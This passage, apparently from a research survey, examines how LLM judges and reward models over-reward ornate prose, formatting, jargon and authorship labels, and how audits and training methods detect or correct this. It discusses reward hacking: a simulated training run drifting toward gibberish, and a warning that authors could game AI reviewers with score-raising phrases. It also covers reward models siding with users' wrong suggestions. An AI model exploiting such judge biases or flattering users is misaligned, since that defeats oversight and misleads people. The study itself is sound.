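Birger Moëll, a linguist at Uppsala University, took the opposite approach in *What is Good?* (2026), weakening passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. Moëll rewrote each passage six times by hand. Five versions each weakened one feature, and the sixth weakened all of them. Two reasoning models scored every version out of 10, DeepSeek R1 in five separate runs and Qwen's QwQ in one. The originals scored 9 or 10, and the table shows how many points the average passage lost.

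| What the rewrite weakened | Loss, DeepSeek R1 | Loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| Authorial voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Imagery, including metaphor | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Everything | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Both models' average scores barely changed when Moëll used plainer words or fewer images, but changed a lot when Moëll broke up the sentences or made the voice generic. The effects varied widely between authors. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4, while simpler sentences lowered Fitzgerald's by 6.2. The QwQ column is less reliable because it comes from a single run in which one of the five voice ratings failed.

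The small loss for imagery probably understates what figurative language contributes. Morrison's *Beloved* opens "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom", where 124 is a house. The vocabulary rewrite replaces "venom" with "anger", which removes a metaphor. The voice rewrite begins "The house at 124 was haunted", which removes the personification. Some of the loss in the voice and vocabulary rows therefore comes from removing figures of speech, and the rewrites are far from minimal pairs.

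Famous passages complicate these tests because a judge may recognize them. In a related test with 30 texts, DeepSeek R1 named the author or the work in its written reasoning for four of the five literary passages. A judge that recognizes a passage as Morrison's may keep the score high when a few words change. The wording still affected R1's scores, since the thoroughly weakened versions lost more than half their points.

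To keep recognition of famous passages from affecting the scores, Moëll also wrote five imitations of famous authors with new characters and settings. The Morrison imitation, which began "The barn remembered" and described screams pressed into the barn's beams, averaged 9.0 over the five runs. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, a writer known for restraint, averaged 5.8. The gap is consistent with a preference for conspicuous figurative language, but it comes from two short passages, and the Ishiguro imitation may simply have been worse, since restraint is hard to imitate in a paragraph.

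### Do the two results conflict?

Heilig appears to have found that fancy words raise a model's scores, and Moëll that they hardly matter, but Heilig added ornament to a poor text and Moëll removed it from a good one. A passage by Woolf has many signs of literary skill, so removing one can leave a judge's verdict almost unchanged. The text about the man in the rain has almost none, so the first few added may raise its score a great deal.

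A simple formula shows how one judge could produce both results. Suppose the score is 10 × (1 − e^(−s)), where s adds up all the signs of literary skill in a text, and suppose that ornate vocabulary adds 0.5 to s. Adding ornate vocabulary to a plain text with s = 0.3 raises the score by 2.9 points, from 2.6 to 5.5. Removing it from an excellent text with s = 3.0 lowers the score by only 0.3 points, from 9.5 to 9.2.

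One of Moëll's results doesn't fit this formula, though. If the signs of skill could substitute for one another, removing all of them should lower the score by more than the sum of the separate losses, because each later removal would lower it more. With DeepSeek R1, removing all of them lowered the score by 5.6 points, while the separate losses added up to 8.1. Moëll attributes this to a floor below which scores don't fall. Overlap between the rewrites may also explain it. For example, breaking up sentences changes both structure and rhythm, so the sum counts some of the damage twice.

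Heilig's additions also changed sentence structure as well as vocabulary. "Photons whispering prayers" is a fragment with no main verb, and a judge that is very sensitive to structure might have responded to that. Heilig tested only OpenAI models, while Moëll tested no OpenAI models. To settle the question, one model would have to score both kinds of passage with and without the same ornament.

Heilig's direction, starting with plain prose and changing it, is more relevant to assistants than testing how much Woolf's prose loses when its wording is simplified. An assistant's explanation of why a laptop slows down starts as plain prose, and training reinforces the changes that raise its score.

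### Experts, ordinary readers and models on short stories

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared how experts, non-experts and AI judges rated the same stories. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write creative stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and had 431 stories after removing unusable ones. The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, and the AI judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. Another 96 people without such training rated a subset of 273 stories. These are the average creativity ratings on a five-point scale.

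| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Ordinary readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| AI judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The AI judges preferred the same group of stories as untrained readers did, but their preference was about 1.5 times as strong. The shared preference supports part of Shevlin's reply. The difference in strength is a problem for a developer who hopes that AI judges will correct the taste of paid raters, because on these stories the judges would have exaggerated it.

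The researchers then looked for measurable features that predicted the ratings. The number of different words in a story most strongly predicted higher ratings from ordinary readers and AI judges, but it had no clear effect on experts' ratings. The researchers measured novelty by how distant in meaning a story's main words were from one another, and more novel stories tended to get lower ratings from both ordinary readers and AI judges. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that complexity can look like creativity to untrained readers.

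That conclusion is uncertain because the number of different words in a story of at most a few sentences largely measures length, and the models wrote longer stories. The regression also had no term for whether a person or a model wrote the story. If AI judges preferred the models' stories for any reason, the regression would tend to show a preference for features common in those stories and against features common in the human ones. The negative result for novelty therefore doesn't show that AI judges dislike new ideas, and it doesn't contradict Heilig, whose nonsense was novel in a different way. The judges may also have favored stories by related models, since an earlier version of each of the three judges, or another model in its family, wrote some of the stories.

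The researchers asked ordinary readers how they told AI stories from human ones. They described AI stories as "verbose", "hard to read" and full of "lots of pointless adjectives", and human stories as "easier to follow" and "more enjoyable". Yet as a group they rated the AI stories more creative. Some of the people who complained may not have been the ones who gave high marks. Or readers may have taken elaborate wording as a sign of creativity, which the form asked about, without enjoying it.

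*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) found a similar split. The researchers chose ten human stories of about 500 words from the winners of a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o extracted each story's premise, then wrote a new story from the premise alone. Readers who didn't know the origin of the stories recognized the model's versions as kitschy, even when they liked them better. A developer who asked only which story readers preferred would therefore reward the kitsch, but might avoid this by also asking how kitschy the stories were.

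### When judges think they know the author

The experts in the short-story study correctly guessed whether a person or a model had written a story 94% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary readers and 71% for the AI judges. None of them were told who wrote each story, but the experts may have marked down stories they suspected were written by AI, which could explain some of their preference for human stories. Suspicion can't explain the ordinary readers' ratings, because they usually recognized the AI stories and still rated them higher.

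*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested how authorship labels affect judgments of style. The study used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version in 30 of those styles. People and language models then chose the version that better matched the named style. One group saw no authors' names, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels. The percentages show how often each group picked the AI version.

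| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions written by all 14, and swapping the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points. The effect remained when Haverals and Martin used the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they credited the AI version to "an award-winning AI", so it didn't depend on Queneau's fame.

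The Bradley–Terry formula from the first section can measure the effect of an authorship label on the same scale as the effect of a metaphor. Swapping the labels moves the human label from one text to the other, so it changes the gap between their scores by twice the label's effect. By this calculation, a human label adds about 0.28 to a text's score when people judge and 0.72 when the models do. Between two otherwise equal texts, people would choose the one labeled as human-written 57% of the time, and the models would choose it 67% of the time. For comparison, the figurative version of the laptop answer had an advantage of 0.20.

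The models also changed their reasons to suit the label. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram that may not contain the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt contained it nine times. The AI judges chose this version 29% of the time with the correct labels and 64% of the time with the labels swapped. GPT-4o Mini praised it for "effectively omitting" the letter. People were less likely to choose it when it was labeled as human-written, though only about thirty people saw it in each condition. Models evidently write plausible reasons for choices that have other causes. Moëll found a milder case, in which DeepSeek R1 often praised precise vocabulary but hardly lowered a score when the vocabulary became simpler.

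In the science fiction exercise, Queneau's version has a Martian and invented words such as "vrxtz", whereas GPT-4 mostly turned the bus into a shuttle and the overcoat into a "space jacket". When the passages were unlabeled, the models preferred GPT-4's more conventional version in 30 of 38 trials, while people split evenly. So AI judges do not always reward strange wording. These models had to decide which passage was better science fiction, and familiar genre elements may have counted for more than invention.

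Beliefs about the author especially affect how readers judge metaphors. Haverals and Martin cite an earlier experiment in which readers found the same metaphorical statements more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. Readers seem to try harder to find meaning in words they attribute to a poet, and metaphors leave more room for interpretation.

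In ordinary preference data, both answers usually come from an assistant, so the effect of an author label would cancel out. Perceived authorship could still matter if the style itself suggested an author. A judge might give ornate prose some of the credit shown in the table if it took the prose for a literary writer's work, or take credit away if it associated the prose with chatbots. Neither Heilig nor Moëll tested this by attaching different names to the same ornate text.

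### When the judge supplies the reward

When an AI judge labels pairs for a reward model, a small difference in score may become a strong preference, because a model's repeated judgments vary less than those of a crowd of people. DeepSeek R1's scores for the same text had an average standard deviation of 0.33 points across Moëll's runs. If its real scores for two answers differed by 0.56, the loss for imagery in Moëll's table, and each score varied independently by that standard deviation, it would rank the answer with imagery higher about 88% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would learn a gap of about 2, ten times the gap in the laptop example, so what looked like one of the weakest effects in the table would become a strong incentive to use imagery.

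When the judge's scores serve directly as the reward, its worst mistakes may do nothing at first. Imagine a judge that gives a plain explanation 6 out of 10, an ornate one 7 and gibberish 9, and a developer who divides these scores by ten to get the reward. The starting model writes plainly 95% of the time, ornately 5% of the time, and produces gibberish once in a million answers. With β at 0.1, repeated rounds of training would have these results:

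| Rounds of training | Plain | Ornate | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 13% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 48% | 51% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% | 28% |

After the first round, the assistant's prose is slightly more ornate, and a developer would have to read tens of thousands of answers to find any gibberish. The judge's preference for gibberish matters only once training has made it common enough to appear regularly among the answers being judged. In practice, developers would notice the problem long before the fifth round, and most combine several rewards, some of which penalize nonsense. The more plausible danger is the one shown in the middle column, where the prose becomes steadily more ornate but no single answer looks broken.

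The judge's instructions would affect how far this goes. When Moëll asked DeepSeek R1 to rate literary quality, it gave clear and accurate news writing only 6 out of 10 and literary prose 9 or 10. That ranking is sensible for a fiction prize. But a developer who used similar instructions for answers about tax or laptops would be asking for the wrong thing, and the assistant could learn to write ornate explanations even if the judge made no mistakes.

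Heilig believes that such tastes could pass from one generation of models to the next, because companies increasingly use models to judge other models' work. He reports that successive GPT models gave high ratings to nonsense, but it is an inference that a judge's ratings caused the next model to share its taste or to write more ornately. The models could also resemble one another because they learned from much of the same text, or because human raters with the same preferences helped train each of them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing which judge supplied the reward for each version and training otherwise identical models with a different judge.

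Shevlin pointed to a risk that requires no training. Some academic journals use language models to review submissions, and he warned that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation". An author who found phrases that reliably raised a model's rating could add them to a paper. Heilig's mixed results with arguments suggest that finding such phrases would take some trial and error, but an author with access to the same model could test many versions before submitting one.

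## Audits of reward models for stylistic bias

A reward model outputs only a number, so an auditor tests it with minimal pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ in one feature. The auditor measures how often the model scores the version with the feature higher, then has people choose between the same versions. If the model favors bulleted lists in 90% of pairs and people do too, its scores reflect human preferences. If people favor them in only 60%, the model exaggerates those preferences.

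### Lists, jargon and flattery

A language model usually writes the altered version, and it rarely changes only what the auditor asked for. When it adds a metaphor to the explanation of a slow laptop, it may also replace a clumsy verb, and the score may rise because of the new verb. To control for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any general polish would appear in both and cancel out. This works only to the extent that the two rewrites are equally polished.

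The audit covered five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version uses "hemodynamic homeostasis". The sycophantic version opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs of answers.

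All four reward models in the study were trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. They preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, the most lopsided result in the paper. They also agreed with people most on structure, since people liked lists about as much. For jargon and for vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority of voters on more than half of the pairs. Averaged over the five features, the models tended to choose responses with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly tended to choose those with less (−0.12).

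The paper's headline figure is that models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. This is hard to interpret as a measure of bias, because two raters choosing at random would disagree half the time without either being biased. The gap between the rates at which models and people favored a feature is a better measure, and it averaged 20.5 percentage points. With 100 pairs per feature, chance alone can move either rate by several points.

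Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, close to the 55% in the laptop example. But people chose jargon less often in the minimal pairs than in the training data. One likely reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise, so raters choose the expert answer and the reward model learns to reward the vocabulary as well as the expertise.

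A reward model could learn to over-reward metaphors in the same way, even if no rater cares about metaphors. If the models that explain things best also use the most metaphors, raters who pick good explanations will train the reward model to favor metaphors.

To correct the bias, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. These new pairs taught the reward models that an answer with the feature could lose. The researchers added some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data varied, then trained the reward models further. The table shows the change in how often the models disagreed with people.

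| Feature | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' and people's preference rates halved to 10 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The correction worsened results for structure and sycophancy because the models had not favored those features more than people did.

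The same method would be risky for metaphor. If the added metaphors appeared only in rejected answers, the reward model would learn to penalize all metaphors, including apt ones. A developer would also need pairs in which the preferred answer is the one with an apt metaphor.

### Bold text and emojis

Formatting allows cleaner pairs because a program can remove it without changing any words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers that used a given format, removed it, and recorded how often several judges preferred the formatted version. Each format had 200 pairs, and a judge with no preference would choose the formatted version 50% of the time.

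| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (AI judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |

Nearly every judge favored bold text, but the judges differed sharply on emojis and exclamation marks, the features in the table closest to whimsy. People seem to have little preference about emojis. In votes from Chatbot Arena, emojis appeared in 0.73% of winning answers and 0.62% of losing ones. Training with GPT-4 Turbo's judgments would therefore lead an assistant to use more emojis, and training with FsfairX would lead it to use fewer, though neither change would reflect a clear human preference.

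OffsetBias, in the last row, is a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further to remove several other biases. That training reduced its preference for bold but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

Very little data can create such a preference. The researchers removed every pair containing lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. That model chose lists 51% of the time. They then added a small number of pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the new reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time. In a dataset of 70,000 pairs, 0.7% is about 500 pairs. All of the added pairs favored lists, whereas real raters are inconsistent, so 500 ordinary choices between a metaphor and a plain phrase would have a weaker effect. But a developer could easily overlook 500 pairs from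 one group of raters who liked imagery.

### What persists in newer reward models

Many of these models are now old, and formatting biases their successors much less. In the Hard setting of the RM-Bench test, style favors the wrong answer. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models do little better than guessing in this setting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores between 42% and 57% for several older models, including two trained on the Skywork data that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied. The best model in the newer Skywork-V2 series scores 93.5%, although the smallest scores only 54.8%.

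*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited three Skywork-V2 reward models, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one called DeBERTa. It tested for length bias by pairing a wrong answer to a school math problem with either a concise or a long-winded correct answer. DeBERTa picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several of the newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one, because their developers had chosen training data to remove length bias and had overcorrected. Training a reward model not to favor ornate prose could likewise make it penalize good analogies.

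Other biases persisted in all five models. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also favored certain positions in a list of options. The models sided with a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise judged correctly.

The new bias most relevant here is a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers and calculated each one's probability per byte under ten language models. They then subtracted the median of the other nine models' figures from each model's figure, to control for how easy the answer was to predict in general. A high result for Qwen, for example, means that the answer sounds more like Qwen than like the other models. Finally, they checked whether answers that sounded like a given model earned higher or lower rewards.

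The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size for every reward model, and for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, some positive and some negative. Squared, these correspond to about 1% of the variation in reward rank on average and 4 to 16% in the strongest cases. A language model's verbal tics are part of its style, so rewarding its style could also reward its tics. But the answers were not minimal pairs, so they could differ in quality as well as style. If a language model tends to write good explanations, answers resembling its own will score higher for their quality, and the correlation can't separate that from a preference for its phrasing.

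The paper's correction works inside the reward model, without retraining it. Just before producing a score, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over answers with a feature and over answers without it, and subtract one average from the other. After scaling to length 1, the difference is a direction, p, that stands for the feature. They then replace h with

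h − (p·h)p,

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. If the reward is a weighted sum w·h, as it is in most reward models, the correction lowers the score by (p·h)(w·p). The first factor is how much of the feature the answer has, and the second is how much the model pays for it.

This correction reduced the biases for length, uncertainty and position, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell no lower than 69.3%, from 70.1%. It failed for sycophancy because reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right. The researchers do not expect such a simple correction to work for model style either.

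Figurative language is probably one of the hard cases. Correcting for a "contains a metaphor" direction would lower the reward for apt and silly metaphors equally, because aptness depends on the subject and the reader. *BiasReducer* (2026) could partly address this, since it chooses which features to correct for each new dataset. It deals with features such as length and confidence, but a similar method might reduce the reward for metaphor in technical answers and not in poems.

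### What comes from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a score, and training it on preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked whether the original model's biases remain after this training.

Researchers had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For reward models built on Google's Gemma, an average of five of the top ten answers concerned relationships, and none concerned achievement or independence. For those built on Meta's Llama, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. An earlier comparison looked at two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The Gemma-based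 model ranked variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model ranked "Freedom" highest. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training, but with 77,000 preference pairs it never closed. Roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset were needed to largely remove it, and even that many did not do the same for the gaps between reward models built on Qwen and the other two.

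These experiments concern values, not style, and Christian and colleagues say that preference training handles style and tone effectively, so it is only possible that a preference for metaphor survives in the same way. The formatting study provides slight evidence that it could. After the researchers deleted every training pair containing bold text, their reward model still chose bold 57.5% of the time. The preference data could not have taught it this directly, so the most likely source is the Llama model it started from. But Meta had already trained that model on preferences, so the preference for bold may have come from earlier raters rather than from internet text.

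If a reward model's preference for figurative language does come from pretraining, hiring more careful raters would not be enough to remove it. Suppose raters are indifferent between the desk metaphor and the literal explanation of a slow laptop, but the reward model scores the metaphor 0.10 higher because of its pretraining. Under the assumptions of the first section's example, with β at 0.1, training would still raise the share of figurative answers from 5% to about 12.5%. The inherited preference might also favor familiar figures of speech over new ones, since a language model mainly learns which words usually follow others.

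Comparing reward models built on Gemma and Llama would reveal only the biases that differ between them. Both were trained on similar text, so they might share a bias toward imagery. A better test would be to train a reward model on data in which figurative and literal answers win equally often, and then check whether it still scores one kind higher.

### Searching for biases without a list

An audit that tests for a predefined list of biases will miss any others, and the lists mostly cover features that a program can count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text. Several recent methods instead try to discover biases automatically, so they could in principle detect a preference for metaphor that nobody had suspected.

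Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model read answers with their scores and suggest features that the high-scoring ones might share. Other models then added each suspected feature to answers or removed it. The search kept the most promising features and tried variations on them. Wang et al. counted a feature as a bias if the reward model scored answers higher with it but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, did not prefer them.

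The search covered 20 topics and one reward model, Skywork-V2-8B. It produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them passed a strict test with both the reward model and the judge. The model rewarded triple spaces between words in answers about politics. It also rewarded invented quotations from officials in answers about events that never happened. None of the 17 candidates concerns metaphor or humor.

That absence is weak evidence. If Claude favors metaphors as strongly as the reward model does, the method will not count the preference as a bias, even if people would. The earlier tests of AI judges give some reason to expect that the two share this preference. The search also avoided features that would require large changes to an answer, which may have excluded extended analogies.

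The same study found that preferences depend on the subject. Lists changed Skywork-V2-8B's reward by an average of only 0.02 across a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 in how-to guides. An audit of metaphor that used only one kind of prompt could miss a strong preference in other kinds.

Other searches have come slightly closer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six ways in which answers could earn undeserved reward, including "polished or prestigious language". That category might include literary metaphors, but it would also include formal word choices such as "utilize". *UNMASK* (2026) searched the pairs in RewardBench 2 and found mostly length, formatting and the wording of refusals. It also found a teacherly opening that predicted success in math better than correctness did. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a way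 to turn a reward model into a readable list of criteria, which a developer could check for anything about vivid or playful language.

Work on stories and jokes does not directly measure bias toward figurative language, though it looks more promising. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can pick the best of four stories. GPT-4o, the most accurate existing judge, did so 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Judges were generally more accurate when fluency separated the stories than when creativity did, and reward models tended to favor stories by language models over human ones. Figurative language could have contributed to any of these results, but the stories also differed in plot, character and length. *StoryAlign*'s own reward model was trained partly on human stories paired with versions that a language model had deliberately made worse, so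 it may have learned to prefer whatever wording human authors favor.

For humor, *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a system that predicts which of two jokes people will prefer from 17 features, such as wordplay and exaggeration. It doesn't cover whether a joke is appropriate in an answer about a subject such as tax. The closest evidence on that question is still Movva and colleagues' finding that answers with a serious tone tended to lose in the Tulu data. In the same data, answers without imaginative storytelling also tended to lose, but so did answers with imaginative, descriptive prose, though that correlation was weaker. Conflicting results like these show why correlations in existing data can't replace minimal pairs.

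No published audit appears to have measured a reward model's taste for metaphor, novelty or humor directly.

### The missing audit

An audit for bias toward figurative language would need three versions of each answer: a literal one, one with a figure of speech that fits, and one with a figure of speech that doesn't. In the easiest cases, the versions differ by one word.

| Kind of prompt | Literal | Apt figure | Inapt figure |
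|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Evaporating sweat removes heat from your skin. | Evaporating sweat bails heat out of your skin. | Evaporating sweat auctions heat off your skin. |
| Technical | A memory leak means a program keeps memory it no longer needs. | A memory leak means a program hoards memory it no longer needs. | A memory leak means a program serenades memory it no longer needs. |
| Creative | The last guest left, and the house went quiet. | The last guest left, and the house exhaled. | The last guest left, and the house sneezed. |

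"Leak" is a worn metaphor, but it is also the technical term, so it stays in all three versions. The auditor should put the sentences in answers of normal length and include some items with longer analogies like the desk, using two rewrites to cancel out any polish. Inapt figures of speech will usually be more surprising than apt ones, so the auditor should also measure each version's surprisal and include some literal sentences with unusual words, to check that rarity alone doesn't explain the reward model's scores.

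Before the audit, a separate group would judge which figures of speech fit. Professional writers often disagree about individual phrases, so several people should judge each figure, and the auditor should drop any they disagree on. Other people would then choose between versions under ordinary rating instructions. In two more groups, each person would see only one version. One group would rate its accuracy, and the other would rate how much they liked it. AI judges should not replace any of these people, because they may share the bias being audited.

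To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 55%, an auditor needs about 800 pairs, so the 100 pairs per feature that Bharadwaj and colleagues used would be too few. Making two comparisons with the literal version for each of three kinds of prompt would take 4,800 pairs. If three people judged each pair, they would make 14,400 choices, which would cost about $14,400 at the dollar per choice that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid. Comparing a reward model with people requires still more data, because the model's preference rate and people's are both uncertain.

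Reward models also use different scales, so a score gap of 0.2 may reflect a stronger preference in one model than in another. The auditor should first rescale each model's scores so that, on ordinary pairs, they predict how often people choose each answer. The auditor can then compare the gaps with those in the first section.

Suppose that in technical answers people choose an apt figure of speech over the literal version 55% of the time and an inapt one 35% of the time. A reward model whose scores imply 65% and 50% would over-reward both. For the apt figure, the score gap would be 0.62 instead of 0.20, and at β = 0.1 that excess alone would multiply the odds of using it by about 65. For the inapt figure, the excess would be larger, about 0.62, so the model would be rewarding figures largely regardless of whether they fit. The clearest evidence of over-reward would be a model that scores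 inapt figures above literal wording when people choose the literal version.

An audit would provide evidence against over-reward if the model's gaps were no larger than people's for either kind of figure, on all three kinds of prompt, and if the model separated apt from inapt figures as well as people do. The margin of error would have to be small enough to rule out even a slight excess, since training can amplify one. If the model's gaps matched people's in creative writing but exceeded them in technical answers, the over-reward would be limited to some kinds of prompt. If its gaps were smaller than people's in every case, the model would be under-rewarding figures.

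A reward model that matched people's choices would meet only the least demanding of the three standards in the first section. The accuracy ratings would help test it against the stricter one. The versions state the same facts, so if people rated the apt version as more accurate, their choices would probably include some unearned credit, and a model that reproduced those choices perfectly would include it too. If people liked the apt version more but rated it equally accurate, the extra reward would be for pleasure, which may be deserved in a story but less so in an explanation of a memory leak.

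To test for verbal tics, another group would have to read sets of twenty consecutive answers from the same assistant. Some sets would use a new figure of speech in each answer, and others would repeat the same one.

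## Training experiments that reward or correct novelty and ornament

An audit can measure how much a metaphor raises a response's reward, but only a training experiment can show how that reward changes an assistant's prose. No published experiment appears to have rewarded or penalized metaphor by itself. The closest experiments reward variety and novelty, train models on professional writers' edits of AI prose, or suppress one rhetorical figure.

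### Giving unusual winners more weight

Training on preferences tends to make a model's writing less varied. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which follows one model family's fiction through successive training stages, cites earlier work in which models trained with RLHF produced less varied output than models trained to imitate examples. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues tried to preserve variety by changing direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

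DPO makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Chung and colleagues multiplied each pair's influence by the deviation of the chosen answer, which is its average distance from the other answers to the same prompt:

new loss = deviation of the chosen answer × ordinary DPO loss.

They calculated distance using embeddings of meaning, style or both, and rescaled the deviations so that the lowest for each prompt was 0 and the average was 1. If three of four explanations of why a laptop slows down used the same desk metaphor and one used the houseguest metaphor, the desk answers would each get a weight of 0 and the houseguest answer a weight of 4. Raters' choices of a desk answer would then have no effect on training, and their choices of the houseguest answer would count four times as much as usual. The houseguest answer has this extra influence only in pairs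 that it wins, so it isn't rewarded just for being unusual.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction from one another's prompts, and treated upvotes as preferences. They measured quality with another model trained to predict upvotes. Of the six versions trained with weighted DPO, two scored lower on quality than ordinary DPO and four scored about the same or higher. The best version's stories were almost as varied as the human-written ones and scored close to GPT-4o's on quality. The Decoder, a news site, reported a 23% gain in variety and a 5% loss in quality.

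That quality score is weak evidence about prose. It placed the human stories below GPT-4o's, although the scoring model had learned from votes on human stories, so it may partly reward polish. Five of the paper's own authors also compared the outputs, without knowing which model had written what. They read summaries because eight full stories would have been too much to compare at once. They picked the new model's set of four stories as containing the best story more often than GPT-4o's set (68% to 24%) and ordinary DPO's (50% to 34%), though the difference from DPO was not significant.

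Asking for the best story in a set also favors variety. If one model's stories varied 1.3 times as much in quality as another's and were 0.2 standard deviations worse on average, its best story out of four would still tend to be better. The result is useful for a writer who wants several drafts to choose from, but it doesn't show that a typical story was as good. Readers who saw only summaries also couldn't tell whether the sentences had become more or less ornate.

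### Odder ideas in plainer words

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended the same idea to four qualities of the chosen answer. In their method, each pair's weight is

λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality,

where each λ sets how much one quality counts. Diversity is the deviation that Chung and colleagues used. Surprise is how improbable the answer is under another language model, and quality is the score from a Skywork reward model. Novelty depends on how far apart in meaning an answer's words are, compared with the words of other good answers to the prompt. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, an answer whose words are unusually close in meaning also counts as novel.

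The preference data came from psychologists' creativity tests, in which people had rated other people's answers for creativity. Only 675 of the 42,058 training pairs were about metaphors. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with different combinations of weights. Each version rewarded for one quality scored highest on that quality, and the researchers report no considerable drop in overall quality. The evaluation included metaphor prompts, but the main results are averages over all tasks.

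Quality fell slightly as novelty rose. Adding the quality term to a reward for novelty, diversity or surprise raised the model's quality score but reduced the rewarded trait. On the external test NoveltyBench, a model trained only to imitate highly rated answers scored slightly higher on quality than the novelty-trained models. The main quality measure was not fully independent, because it came from a reward model trained on the same creativity ratings. None of the tests measured coherence separately.

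The fifteen online raters judged only creativity. They chose between endings to sentences such as "At a sleepover we..." and made 320 comparisons, or about sixteen for each pairing of a new model with a baseline. The version rewarded for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four baselines, including GPT-4o. The version that also had the quality term did slightly worse. With sixteen comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so only large differences are informative. The raters saw each model's highest-scoring answers on the automatic measures, not typical ones.

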